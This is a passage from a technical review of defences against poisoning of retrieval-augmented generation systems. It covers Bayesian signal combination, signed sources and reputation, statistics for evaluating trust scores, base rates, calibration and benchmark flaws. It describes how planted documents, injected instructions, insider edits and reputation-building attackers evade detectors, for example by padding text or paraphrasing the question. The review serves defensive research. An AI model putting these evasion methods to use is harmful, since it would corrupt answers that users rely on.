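The training data came from a language model that rewrote genuine passages to add invented facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning. Kumar and colleagues warn that the classifiers need labelled examples of poisoned text and may need retraining when attackers change their style. Real attacks rarely come with labels, so developers usually generate the poisoned examples themselves. A classifier trained on these examples can learn to recognize the generator's output instead of the attack.

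Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found this fault in their own classifier. Its features include the document's length, whether the document contains the question almost word for word, its embedding, and how it compares with the other retrieved documents. They trained the classifier on planted medical documents made from one set of templates, and it made no errors when they tested it on documents made from another set.

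The planted documents were typically about 42 words long, much shorter than the clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym then padded them to a normal length with randomly ordered words from clean text. The false claims were unchanged, but the classifier now missed 98.6% of the planted documents. It had learned to treat short documents as planted and longer ones as safer. Testing on new templates had not exposed the problem because those documents were short too.

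Without the length feature, the classifier missed only 2.6% of the padded documents. A classifier built from decision trees missed none, even with that feature. But the copied question still helped both classifiers. When Kumar and Sahaym removed it and also padded the text, every version missed at least 99% of the documents.

Testing a classifier on held-out documents from the same generator as its training data is a weak test. A developer should also hold out all documents from one generator, and add clean documents that match the planted ones in length and style. Otherwise, when signals disagree in a new kind of attack, the classifier's output will depend on incidental patterns in the training data.

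### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for combining evidence when its strength is known. It starts with the prior odds, the odds that a document is planted before the detector examines it. Each signal then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how often the signal appears in planted documents divided by how often it appears in clean ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{planted}\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(\text{clean}\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}=\frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{clean})}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(E_i\mid\text{planted})}{P(E_i\mid\text{clean})}.$$

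Suppose 2% of retrieved documents are planted, so the prior odds are 1 to 49. The table uses invented frequencies for three signals.

| Evidence | Frequency in planted documents | Frequency in clean documents | Likelihood ratio | Probability of being planted so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 2% |
| Contradicts another document | 60% | 10% | 6 | 11% |
| Opens with the question | 45% | 3% | 15 | 65% |
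| Contains no instruction-like phrase | 90% | 99% | 0.91 | 63% |

The third signal is reassuring but barely changes the result, because most planted documents contain no such phrase either. A weighted sum with poorly chosen weights could let this signal cancel one of the warnings. A missing signal has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013), a paper on the scoring rules of an early medical expert system, points out that the logarithms of likelihood ratios add, a property the philosopher Charles Peirce noted in 1878. This design therefore also adds up its signals, but measured frequencies determine how much each signal contributes.

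The result depends heavily on the prior. If only one retrieved document in a thousand is planted, the same evidence gives a probability of about 8% instead of 63%. If a developer takes the prior from a test set in which 30% of documents are planted, the probability rises to 97%.

The frequencies also depend on the attack. The ratio of 15 assumes that many attackers copy the question. If they start paraphrasing it, their poisoned documents will lack a copied question, and the detector will multiply the odds that those documents are poisoned by 0.57 (55% divided by 97%).

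### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the signals are conditionally independent. Among planted documents, the presence of one signal must not change the probability of another, and the same must hold among clean documents. Detectors often violate this condition because several of their signals measure nearly the same thing.

Suppose the detector in the example adds a second contradiction check that uses the same NLI model and always gives the same result as the first. Multiplying by 6 again raises the probability from 63% to 91%, although the second check adds no information. If the NLI model wrongly flags a contradiction in a clean document, that error counts twice.

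The correct ratio for the second check depends on the first check's result. Suppose that, among documents the first check flags, the second flags 95% of the planted ones and 80% of the clean ones. The second check's ratio is then only 1.19, and the probability rises to 66%.

A weighted sum can also count evidence twice, as the Trust Index does with contradictions between documents. Similarly, when filters run in series, a second filter that makes the same errors as the first adds delay but little protection.

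*FIBER* (2026), a method for detecting AI-written text, multiplies only two ratios, one for its main detector and one for the combined pattern of verdicts from several others. It treats the two as independent as a practical approximation. It also lets the developer raise each ratio to a power. If two checks each have a ratio of 6 and always agree, raising each ratio to the power of one half gives $\sqrt6\times\sqrt6=6$, which counts the evidence once. GauntletScore, the claim checker described earlier, limits how far any one answer can shift the odds, which also limits the damage from repeated evidence.

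A system can also act on disagreement between its signals. *BayesRAG* (2026), which retrieves text and images together, measures the conflict between its similarity signals and sets the likelihood to zero if the conflict is too strong. This suits a search for matching material, but in a poison detector it would let any faulty signal remove good documents. *RAG-H* (Ceraku), a system for security analysts, instead sends cases with a detected contradiction to a person, even if the overall trust score is high.

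### The source as prior evidence

A document's source can set the prior odds before the detector reads the text. In the system that Kumar and Sahaym describe, a source's record multiplies the odds by a factor $\kappa$ between 0.25 for the most trusted sources and 20 for the least. The operator also chooses $\rho$, the cost of missing a planted document divided by the cost of blocking a clean one. The system blocks a document when the probability from its text, $\hat p$, satisfies

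$$\hat p\ge\frac{1}{1+\rho\,\kappa}.$$

With $\rho=5$, the threshold is 17% for a source with a neutral record, 44% for the most trusted source and 1% for the least trusted. The example document, at 63%, would be blocked even if it came from the most trusted source, because the limit on $\kappa$ prevents a good reputation from outweighing strong evidence in the text. TriShieldRAG's trust score, by contrast, never drops a document from a trusted source, so only the separate check at the entrance to the corpus could stop this one.

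The formula assumes that the source and the text provide independent evidence, which is not always true. Public forums, for example, contain more informal writing than government websites, so a detector that penalizes both forums and informal writing partly counts the same fact twice.

### Signed documents and compromised insiders

A source label is useful only if attackers cannot forge it. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes digital signatures for government document collections. The publisher computes a hash of the document, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, and uses a private key to sign the hash, the source's name and the date. The RAG system checks the signature before adding the document to the corpus.

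Each source also has a trust level, from 1.0 for official legal texts to 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unsigned material. RAGShield multiplies a document's similarity to the question by this level, so a public comment with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.27 and ranks below a regulation with a similarity of 0.5. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the same kind of multiplication. With multiplication, a document that has nothing to do with the question scores low even if its source is trusted, whereas in TriShieldRAG's sum a high trust level can make up for low similarity.

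A signature proves who published a text and that nobody has changed it since, but an employee with a valid key can still sign a false document. Patil tested signatures alone and together with checks that compare new documents with the existing corpus. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attacker | No defence | Signatures only | Signatures and content checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13% | 0% | 0% |
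| Outsider with a forged signature | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| Insider who also knows the defence | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| Insider who edits existing documents | – | – | 17.5% |

Signatures alone had no effect on insiders. The content checks stopped insiders who added new documents, but did not examine documents already in the corpus. When an insider changed one number, such as 1788 to 1789, in each of 20 existing passages, RAGShield detected none of the changes. Patil recommends storing the hash of every document and requiring a new signature for each edit. This would expose unauthorized edits, but not edits by someone allowed to sign them.

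The zeros for insiders deserve caution. One of the content checks flags a new document if its embedding is similar, but not almost identical, to that of an authoritative text, which would also be true of a genuine policy change. Patil reports no false alarms but describes adding only attack documents to the established corpus, so the test does not show how often the checks would flag legitimate new ones. The test was also small, with 500 passages and 63 attack documents, and used a simplified stand-in for the signatures.

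Embeddings are also bad at catching changed numbers. Mohanty and colleagues describe later work on RAGShield in which texts that differed in a single figure had an embedding similarity above 0.999. That version instead extracts the numbers and checks them against several official sources and a calendar of when legitimate changes are due.

### Reputations that change

A system can track how reliable sources have been when they have no signature or their signature has been misused. For each source, Kumar and Sahaym store the number of documents that reviewers found to be planted and the number they found to be clean.

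Suppose we treat a new source as if it had already supplied one planted and nine clean documents, the average for the corpus. Its $\kappa$ is then a neutral 1. After reviewers approve 20 of its documents, the odds that a document is planted fall from 1 in 9 to 1 in 29, and $\kappa$ falls to 0.31. If reviewers then find three planted documents, the odds rise to 4 in 29 and $\kappa$ rises to 1.24, slightly worse than neutral.

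An attacker can exploit this by publishing accurate documents until the source has earned trust. In a simulation by Kumar and Sahaym, reviewers then had to find 19 planted documents in a row to return the source's rating to neutral if the initial chance that a document is planted was set at 34%, or three if it was set at 5%. Planted documents that reviewers miss do not lower the rating. An attacker who takes over an established account also inherits its reputation immediately.

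Reviews gradually lose weight in the system as they age, and good reviews lose it faster than bad ones. This makes it harder for a source to hide occasional planted documents among many accurate ones, but it also lowers honest sources' ratings when reviewers make mistakes. With the 5% starting assumption, a source's rating becomes worse than neutral once reviewers mark more than 1.3% of its documents as planted, correctly or not.

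Voting can also give more weight to answers from sources with better reputations. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) does this by estimating how reliable each source is. If one source with a weight of 0.9 names Sam Altman and two sources with a weight of 0.3 each name Tim Cook, Altman wins by 0.9 to 0.6, whereas a simple majority vote would choose Cook.

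Ceraku combines signatures, source reputation updated from analysts' feedback, and a measure of how well other documents support each report. In tests where 90 of 300 documents were poisoned, the median share of poisoned documents among the five retrieved fell from about 60% to 40%. But the system answered fewer questions correctly on clean data, partly because it refused to answer when the evidence was weak.

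### When the source label gives away the answer

Experiments can easily overstate how useful source information is. In the TriShieldRAG tests, every planted document carried the source label "POISONED", which gave it a provenance value of 0.1, while ordinary documents from unlisted sources received 0.5. That difference alone gave the ordinary documents a 0.18 advantage in trust score. Mohanty and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic, because an operator who could label planted documents correctly would not need a detector.

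Kumar and Sahaym had the same problem. In their data, the source label alone separated planted from clean documents perfectly (ROC-AUC of 1), so they do not count a result as evidence of detection if it uses source trust. RAGShield's zeros for outside attackers are similar. Those attackers have no valid signature by definition, so the zeros show that the system enforces its signature rule, but not that it can recognize a false document.

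A researcher can check for this leak by running the detector on the source label alone. To test the other signals, the researcher should give the planted documents the same mix of source labels as the clean ones, including trusted sources. The value of source information then needs a separate test with realistic attackers, some with new accounts and others with a reputation they have built or stolen.

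## Testing whether a trust score separates poisoned from clean

The Trust Index uses no information about sources, so it cannot rely on source labels to tell poisoned documents from clean ones in its test. Giri and colleagues also publish enough percentages to recover the underlying counts, which support some of their conclusions and weaken others.

### When doing nothing scores 85%

Each run asks the system the same 50 questions twice, first with a clean corpus and then with one in which Giri and colleagues altered 30% of the documents. This gives 100 samples. A sample counts as poisoned if the document that holds the question's answer is altered in the corpus used, and as clean otherwise. A run therefore has about 15 poisoned samples and 85 clean ones, 50 from the clean corpus and 35 from the altered one.

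A system with no detector is right about the 85 clean samples, which gives it 85% accuracy. The Trust Index reaches 91% with Llama 3.3 70B and a mixture of attacks, only six percentage points higher. The paper reports this as a 7% gain, which is relative to the 85% baseline. With so few poisoned samples, a detector can achieve respectable accuracy by raising few alarms. Giri and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer other measures.

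### The gap between mean scores

One measure of separation is the gap between the mean trust scores of clean and poisoned samples. For the mixture of attacks, the gap was 0.225. Clean samples averaged about 0.83 with Llama, which puts the average for poisoned ones at about 0.6. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so the typical poisoned sample passed.

The gap between the mean scores does not depend on a threshold, but it also does not reflect how widely the scores vary. A gap of 0.2 separates two groups perfectly if every score lies within 0.05 of its group's mean, but poorly if the scores range over half the scale. The gap also poorly predicts accuracy at a fixed threshold. With the larger of two embedding models, the gap was slightly wider for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B (0.199) than for Llama (0.188), yet accuracy was 71% for Qwen and 91% for Llama. Qwen's clean samples averaged only 0.64,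 so many of them fell below the 0.5 threshold.

### ROC-AUC and its margin of error

ROC-AUC takes the spread into account, because it compares individual pairs of samples. Its margin of error depends on the number of samples in each group. A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates the standard error (SE) of a ROC-AUC of $A$ from $n_1$ poisoned and $n_0$ clean samples:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1n_0},\qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

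Medical researchers use this method to plan studies. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, for example, uses it to check that 193 patients are enough to evaluate a blood test. The table shows the method applied to the Trust Index, with 15 poisoned and 85 clean samples.

| Model writing the answers | ROC-AUC | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.67–0.95 |
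| Mistral 7B | 0.79 | 0.65–0.93 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.73 | 0.58–0.88 |

All three intervals lie above 0.5, so the index carries information about poisoning with each model. The intervals overlap too much to show that the index ranks samples better with Llama than with Qwen. Giri and colleagues attribute Qwen's low accuracy to the threshold rather than a lack of signal. That seems largely right, although a ROC-AUC of 0.73 still means that the clean sample looks more suspect in about 27% of pairs of one clean and one poisoned sample.

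These values also depend on the mixture of attacks. Since ROC-AUC is an average over pairs of poisoned and clean samples, its value for a mixture is the weighted average of the values for each kind of attack against the same clean samples. Injected instructions alone would score close to 1. If they make up a quarter of the mixture, the other three kinds must average about 0.74 for Llama to reach 0.81. For an operator who expects only swapped names and numbers, the value should be even lower than 0.74.

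### Recall by kind of attack

With Llama, recall varied widely between the four kinds of attack.

| Attack | Caught (of 15) | Recall | 95% interval | False alarms (of 85) | Gap between means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 15 | 100% | 80–100% | 1 | 0.498 |
| Appended contradiction | 8 | 53% | 30–75% | 1 | 0.311 |
| Subtle change (misleading qualifier) | 3 | 20% | 7–45% | 0 | 0.149 |
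| Swapped name or number | 0 | 0% | 0–20% | 0 | 0.053 |
| Mixture | 6 | 40% | 20–64% | 0 | 0.225 |

The detector raised no alarms for swapped names and numbers, so accuracy was the same as without a detector. The 40% recall for the mixture is close to the plain average of the four separate rates, 43%. It depends as much on the attacks in the test as on the detector, and a test with more injected instructions would have produced a higher figure.

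The intervals are wide because each one rests on 15 samples. They are Wilson intervals, which for an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ samples run between

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

The more familiar formula, $\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, fails when a detector catches everything. For 15 out of 15, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the result were certain. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies it for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such formulas on simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Wilson and Bayesian intervals remained reliable. For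 15 out of 15, the Bayesian interval runs from 79% to nearly 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals, made by resampling the test data, are too narrow for small samples. Giri and colleagues used a bootstrap for the mixture's F1 score of 57 and got an interval from 25 to 80, so the real uncertainty may be even larger. Estimating a recall near 50% to within ten points either way takes roughly 100 different poisoned questions.

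### Repeated runs of the same questions

Giri and colleagues repeated the mixed test five times with new answers from Llama, and recall was 40.0% every time. They take this stability as a sign that the retrieved evidence determines the verdict, not the wording of a particular answer. However, they used a fixed random seed to sample the questions and choose which documents to poison, so every repeat had the same questions and attacks.

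They then pooled runs to calculate ROC-AUC and test new thresholds. For Llama, the published percentages are consistent with 120 poisoned samples, or eight runs of 15. Treating these as 120 separate tests would give a recall of 41% with an interval of 32% to 50%, less than half as wide as the interval for a single run.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how misleading such pooling can be. They had 16 language models solve 99 programming problems five times each. For predicting performance on new problems, intervals from the pooled runs were only about half as wide as they should have been. Pooling $R$ runs understates the variance by a factor of

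$$1+(R-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same question. The median in their data was 0.74. With that value and eight runs, the factor is 6.2, so 120 poisoned samples carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. The correlation for the Trust Index may be even higher, since its recall did not change between repeats. The remedy is to resample whole questions, with all their runs, when calculating an interval.

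The 85 clean samples in a single run also come from only 50 questions, 35 of which appear twice. The upper limit of about 4% on the index's true false-positive rate assumes 85 independent samples. For 50 independent questions, the limit is about 7%.

Questions can also depend on each other through the planted text. In *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026), the questions in each group of ten share the same planted passages, so one unusually good passage can affect several results. Dahal and Xiong therefore resample the ten groups in each dataset instead of its 100 questions.

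### A separate threshold for each model

The best threshold differs between models, so Giri and colleagues chose one for each. They set it at the tenth percentile of trust scores for half of the clean samples, which should flag about 10% of clean samples. They then tested it on the other clean samples and the poisoned ones.

This test set has a larger share of poisoned samples than the original runs. The published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with 120 poisoned and 340 clean samples for Llama, 90 and 255 for Qwen, and 15 and 43 for Mistral. Trusting every sample would therefore give an accuracy of about 74%, not 85%. The table adds false-positive rates calculated from these counts.

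| Model | Threshold | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 (default) | 84.1% | 40.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 83.0% | 57.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.50 (default) | 65.5% | 53.3% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.43 | 74.5% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.50 (default) | 79.3% | 40.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 74.1% | 53.3% | 18.6% |

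Giri and colleagues conclude that separate thresholds restore accuracy that is competitive with trusting everything. For Qwen, accuracy rose by nine points, but the detector still classified only 257 of 345 samples correctly, compared with 255 for trusting everything. Accuracy fell by about one point for Llama and by five points for Mistral, where it exactly matched the accuracy of trusting everything.

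The new thresholds still have some use, because accuracy weights a missed attack and a false alarm equally. With Llama, the higher threshold caught 20 more poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 25 more clean ones, a tradeoff many operators would accept.

Mistral's false-positive rate was nearly twice the intended 10%. Its threshold came from about 42 clean samples, so it depended on the lowest four or five scores. Such thresholds can also miss their target for reasons other than a small sample. Kumar and Sahaym compared the intended and actual false-positive rates of several filters on four collections. Their version of Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard flagged 9.8% of clean documents, close to the intended 10%, but another filter, DRS, flagged 10.3% instead of the intended 1%.

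A threshold set on clean samples needs no examples of poison, but it controls only the false-positive rate. Dahal and Xiong used 500 clean questions to set detectors to a false-positive rate of 1%. Two of the detectors flag an unusual gap or spread in the retrieval scores of the top five passages. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, each of them stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. With five planted passages and the same thresholds and false-positive rates, neither stopped any of the 96 such answers.

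### New documents: FEVER and secure coding

On FEVER, the set of claims about Wikipedia, the Trust Index scored 73%, compared with 85% for trusting everything. Giri and colleagues conclude that each dataset needs its own calibration. A new threshold would probably remove many of the false alarms, but it cannot change how the index ranks the samples. The mean scores of clean and poisoned samples differed by only 0.035, less than for swapped names and numbers on TruthfulQA, where the detector caught nothing. If the two groups' scores overlap that much, almost any threshold that catches more poison will also flag many more clean samples. Detection on FEVER therefore seems to need better signals as well as a new threshold.

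In the secure-coding test, with 12 poisoned and 68 clean samples, the detector caught all 12 injected instructions and raised two false alarms. In the mixed test, it caught one of 12 poisoned samples. For swapped identifiers and values, it caught 7 of 12 (95% interval about 32% to 81%), but 17 false alarms helped bring accuracy down to 72.5%, below the 85% from trusting every sample.

Forty of the 68 clean samples used the unaltered rules, and the same 40 questions raised no alarm in the contradiction test. The 17 false alarms therefore probably all came from the other 28 clean samples, whose own rules were intact but whose corpus contained swapped ones. The detector would then have flagged 61% of those 28 samples, compared with 58% of the questions whose own rule had a swapped value. It apparently responded to conflicts somewhere in the retrieved set but did not distinguish which questions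 had a poisoned source.

### What counts as a poisoned sample

Some of those 17 alarms may have been justified, because the retriever could have returned a swapped rule alongside the intact one. Whether they count as errors depends on the criterion for labeling a sample as poisoned. The criterion could be that someone altered the sample's source document, that an altered document reached the model, or that the altered document changed the answer.

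| What happened | Label by source | Label by retrieval | Label by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model read the altered source and repeated the false claim | poisoned | poisoned | poisoned |
| The model read the altered source but answered correctly | poisoned | poisoned | clean |
| The retriever did not return the altered source | poisoned | clean | clean |
| The source was intact, but the model read an altered neighbour and answered correctly | clean | poisoned | clean |

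Giri and colleagues label documents by source. Their test counts an altered document as missed even if the retriever never returned it for the detector to check, so they call their recall a conservative lower bound.

That holds only if one removes those cases and leaves the other labels unchanged. Labelling every sample by whether the retriever returned an altered document would also turn some clean samples into poisoned ones. If altered documents are spread at random among the neighbours, about 27 of the 35 questions with an intact source in the altered corpus had at least one altered document in their top five. The detector flagged none of the 35 in the mixed test. If the retriever returned all 15 altered sources, the detector's recall under the new labels would be 6 out of 42, or 14%. If the retriever returned none of the nine sources that the detector missed, recall would be 6 out of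 33, or 18%. Both are well below the published 40%.

The stricter result may also be unfair, because an altered neighbour about another subject may do no harm. Labelling passages by their effect on the output avoids this problem, but the researcher then has to decide what counts as an effect. With one planted passage on HotpotQA, Dahal and Xiong found the attacker's answer in 60 of 100 outputs, but it also appeared in 17 when nothing was planted. In 46 cases it appeared only after the poisoning, and in 45 of those it disappeared when they removed the planted passage.

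An answer can also contain the attacker's words without agreeing with them. A language model acting as a judge decided that only 35 of the 100 answers endorsed the false claim. With Dahal and Xiong's adaptation of TrustRAG, the words still appeared in 60 answers, but the judge counted 11 endorsements. Many of the defended answers mentioned the false claim to question it. The defence looks useless if an attack counts as successful whenever the words appear, but it cuts successful attacks by about two thirds if the answer must endorse the claim. The judge left many answers undecided, but when it gave a definite verdict, it agreed with human reviewers in 64 of 69 cases.

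The right label depends on what the detector is used for. If it cleans a corpus, the label should record whether someone altered the document. If it filters documents after retrieval, the label should record whether the retrieved set contains an altered document. If it checks finished answers, as the full Trust Index does, the label should mainly reflect how the alteration affected the answer.

### When poisoned documents are rare

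A test set with 15 poisoned samples in 100 is convenient, but most real collections probably contain a much smaller share. Suppose one document in 1,000 is poisoned, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. In a collection of 100,000 documents, it would catch 90 of the 100 poisoned ones and wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged documents would be poisoned, a precision of about 1.8%.

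In general, if $\pi$ is the share of documents that are poisoned (the base rate), $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

The table keeps the same detector and changes only the base rate.

| Share poisoned | Caught per 100,000 documents | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13,500 | 4,250 | 76% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
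| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

ROC-AUC is the same in all three rows. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) show the same effect with real detectors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. These detectors check the record of an AI agent's actions for signs that hidden instructions have taken it over. One had a ROC-AUC of 0.88. If 2% of sessions contained an attack, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every attack caught. If 0.1% did, its precision would be 0.4%. In the eleven earlier evaluations the paper covers, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none varied that share.

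Test results also depend on the choice of clean samples. At the same 2%, Abbasi and colleagues' detector had a precision of 11.7% when the clean samples were ordinary sessions and 3.9% when they were harmless sessions that resembled attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a similar weakness in prompt injection detectors. One had an F1 score above 0.98 out of 1 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security topics. A RAG system for a security team would retrieve many such texts, including articles that quote attacks to explain them.

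If one document in 1,000 is poisoned, a detector with 90% recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% to reach 50% precision. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 3,300 different clean documents with no false alarms. The Trust Index's test is too small for this, since it can't rule out a false-positive rate of 4%. If one question in 1,000 had a poisoned source, the index's precision could be anywhere between about 1% and 100%.

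Operators seldom know the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on testing defences against deception, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also suggests restricting checks to the decisions that matter most, which can raise the base rate among the cases checked. In a RAG system, that could mean checking only documents that change the answer.

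The base rate of poisoned documents also differs between the corpus and the retrieved results. Attackers write their texts to be retrieved for particular questions, so planted documents may fill the top five for those questions and be absent from all the others. If the false-positive rate is 5% per document and errors are independent, about 23% of the unaffected questions would lose at least one of their five documents.

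### Ranking well and being right about the odds

All of this concerns discrimination, the ability to score poisoned documents as more suspect than clean ones. *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk models, distinguishes discrimination from calibration, which it calls an often overlooked part of performance. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often documents are poisoned. For example, about 20% of the documents it scores at 0.2 are poisoned.

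A detector can rank documents well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Squaring every score between 0 and 1 keeps the scores in the same order, so ROC-AUC doesn't change, but a score of 0.2 becomes 0.04. A detector that gives every document the average rate of poisoning as its score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate poisoned documents from clean ones.

Researchers often measure calibration by sorting the scores into bins. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of $N$ documents, with an average score of $c_b$ and a share $a_b$ that are actually poisoned, the expected calibration error is

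$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,|c_b-a_b|.$$

The classifier missed nearly all of Kumar and Sahaym's padded documents, even though its ROC-AUC on them was 0.953. Its calibration error was 0.471.

A low calibration error can be misleading when attacks are rare. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested a newer version of Meta's PromptGuard on 778 harmless documents and 60 attacks, which were emails and tables with hidden instructions that inserted scams or misinformation. The overall calibration error was 0.062. For the attacks alone, Biswas reports an error of 0.907, meaning that the detector gave them an average probability of only about 9% of being attacks. Attacks made up 7% of the documents, so even an almost total failure on them could add only about 0.07 to the overall error.

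The figure for the attacks is a useful warning, but it does not measure calibration alone. A detector that gave every one of these documents a score of 0.072, the actual share of attacks, would have an overall calibration error of zero but an error of 0.928 on the attacks. A high value therefore shows that the detector gives attacks low scores, which may be due to poor discrimination, poor calibration or both.

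The Trust Index is not a probability, and a score of 0.5 does not mean even odds of poisoning. Giri and colleagues use "calibration" for moving the threshold, which leaves the scores as they are. To turn the scores into probabilities, a developer would need labelled samples and a function fitted to them, and would then have to correct for the base rate. If the test has a base rate of $\pi$ and the real system one of $\pi'$, the corrected odds are

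$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)},$$

provided that poisoned and clean documents otherwise look the same in both places. A probability of 60% in a test with 15% poison falls to 0.8% when one document in 1,000 is poisoned.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

A calibrated probability makes it possible to derive the threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let $p$ be the probability that a document is poisoned, $C_m$ the cost of letting a poisoned document through, and $C_b$ the cost of blocking a clean one. Passing the document has an expected cost of $pC_m$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_b$. Blocking is cheaper when

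$$(1-p)\,C_b<p\,C_m.$$

Dividing both sides by $C_b$ and writing $r=C_m/C_b$ gives $1-p<rp$, and therefore

$$p>\frac{1}{1+r}.$$

Kumar and Sahaym apply this rule to a source with a neutral record and credit it to Elkan. If the two errors are equally harmful, $r$ is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false block, the threshold is about 9%, and at 100 times it is about 1%.

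Under this rule, low precision is acceptable when a miss is much more harmful than a false block. In the example with one poisoned document in 1,000, a flagged document has a 1.8% chance of being poisoned. If the system has only that yes-or-no flag, blocking is worthwhile when a miss does more than about 55 times as much harm as a false block. That ratio is plausible for a dosage table if other documents contain the same information. It is less plausible for a shopping assistant that would lose thousands of clean product pages.

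Sending doubtful documents to a person adds a third choice. Suppose a review costs $c$ times as much as a false block and the reviewer is always right. Review is then the cheapest option when

$$\frac{c}{r}<p<1-c.$$

With $r=10$ and $c=0.2$, the system should pass documents whose probability of being poisoned is below 2%, block those above 80% and send the rest to a reviewer. If reviews are expensive enough, no documents should go to a reviewer and the simple threshold applies again.

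These rules require the probabilities to be calibrated at the base rate of the system in use. Kumar and Sahaym report that this assumption fails in their tests. They calibrated their classifier on data in which 34% of the candidate documents were planted, then used it on data where the share ranged from 9% to 75%.

An operator without calibrated scores can still compare thresholds by their error rates. For a given threshold, the expected cost per document, in units of one false block, is

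$$\pi\,r\,M+(1-\pi)\,F,$$

where $M$ is the miss rate. With Llama, raising the Trust Index's threshold from 0.50 to 0.71 lowered the miss rate by 16.7 points and raised the false-positive rate by 7.4. At the test's own share of poison, 26%, the higher threshold is better if a miss costs more than 1.25 times as much as a false block. If 1% of samples are poisoned, a miss has to cost about 44 times as much, and at one in 1,000 about 440 times.

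This comparison requires both error rates at each threshold. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning and found that 12 give no false-positive rate at the threshold used, so an operator cannot make the comparison from those 12.

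## When the benchmark makes detection look easy

A detector can have a low miss rate and few false alarms because the test is easy. If every planted document has a feature that clean documents lack, such as an unusual length, a detector can find them all even if it ignores their false claims. Kumar and Sahaym call such a feature a construction cue, because it comes from how researchers construct the test documents. Their own classifier depended on document length, and they test how far published filters depend on similar cues.

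### Ten defences on the same documents

Error rates from different papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own documents, attacks and thresholds. Kumar and Sahaym ran ten defences on the same retrieved documents. Their four corpora consist of medical abstracts, financial reports, legal contracts and general passages for Natural Questions, with 21,000 to 34,000 texts in each. For each corpus, they had 100 target questions and used 20 to set thresholds and 40 for testing. The retriever returned ten documents per question.

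The study covers four kinds of attack. PoisonedRAG (2024) plants five false statements per question. The others plant a false "correction", an instruction to the model, or a text meant to stop the system from answering. In 15 of the 16 combinations of corpus and attack, a program generated the planted text from published templates. The remaining combination uses the passages that Zou and colleagues released for Natural Questions, so its results are the most convincing.

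Three of the ten defences are the same learned classifier with different decision rules, so there are eight distinct methods. One of them, Directional Relative Shifts (DRS), flags embeddings that deviate in directions where clean documents hardly vary.

### Two checks on a test set

The first check, containment, is the share of planted documents that include the target question word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The second, length overlap, is the share whose word count falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the clean corpus. A researcher can calculate both from the planted and clean texts alone, before running any detector. The table gives the values for PoisonedRAG.

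| Corpus | Planted texts containing the question | Planted texts of ordinary length |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 100% | 100% |
| Medical | 100% | 0% |
| Financial | 100% | 91% |
| Legal | 100% | 0% |

The researchers cut the contracts in the legal corpus into pieces of exactly 150 words, so planted text of any other length stands out.

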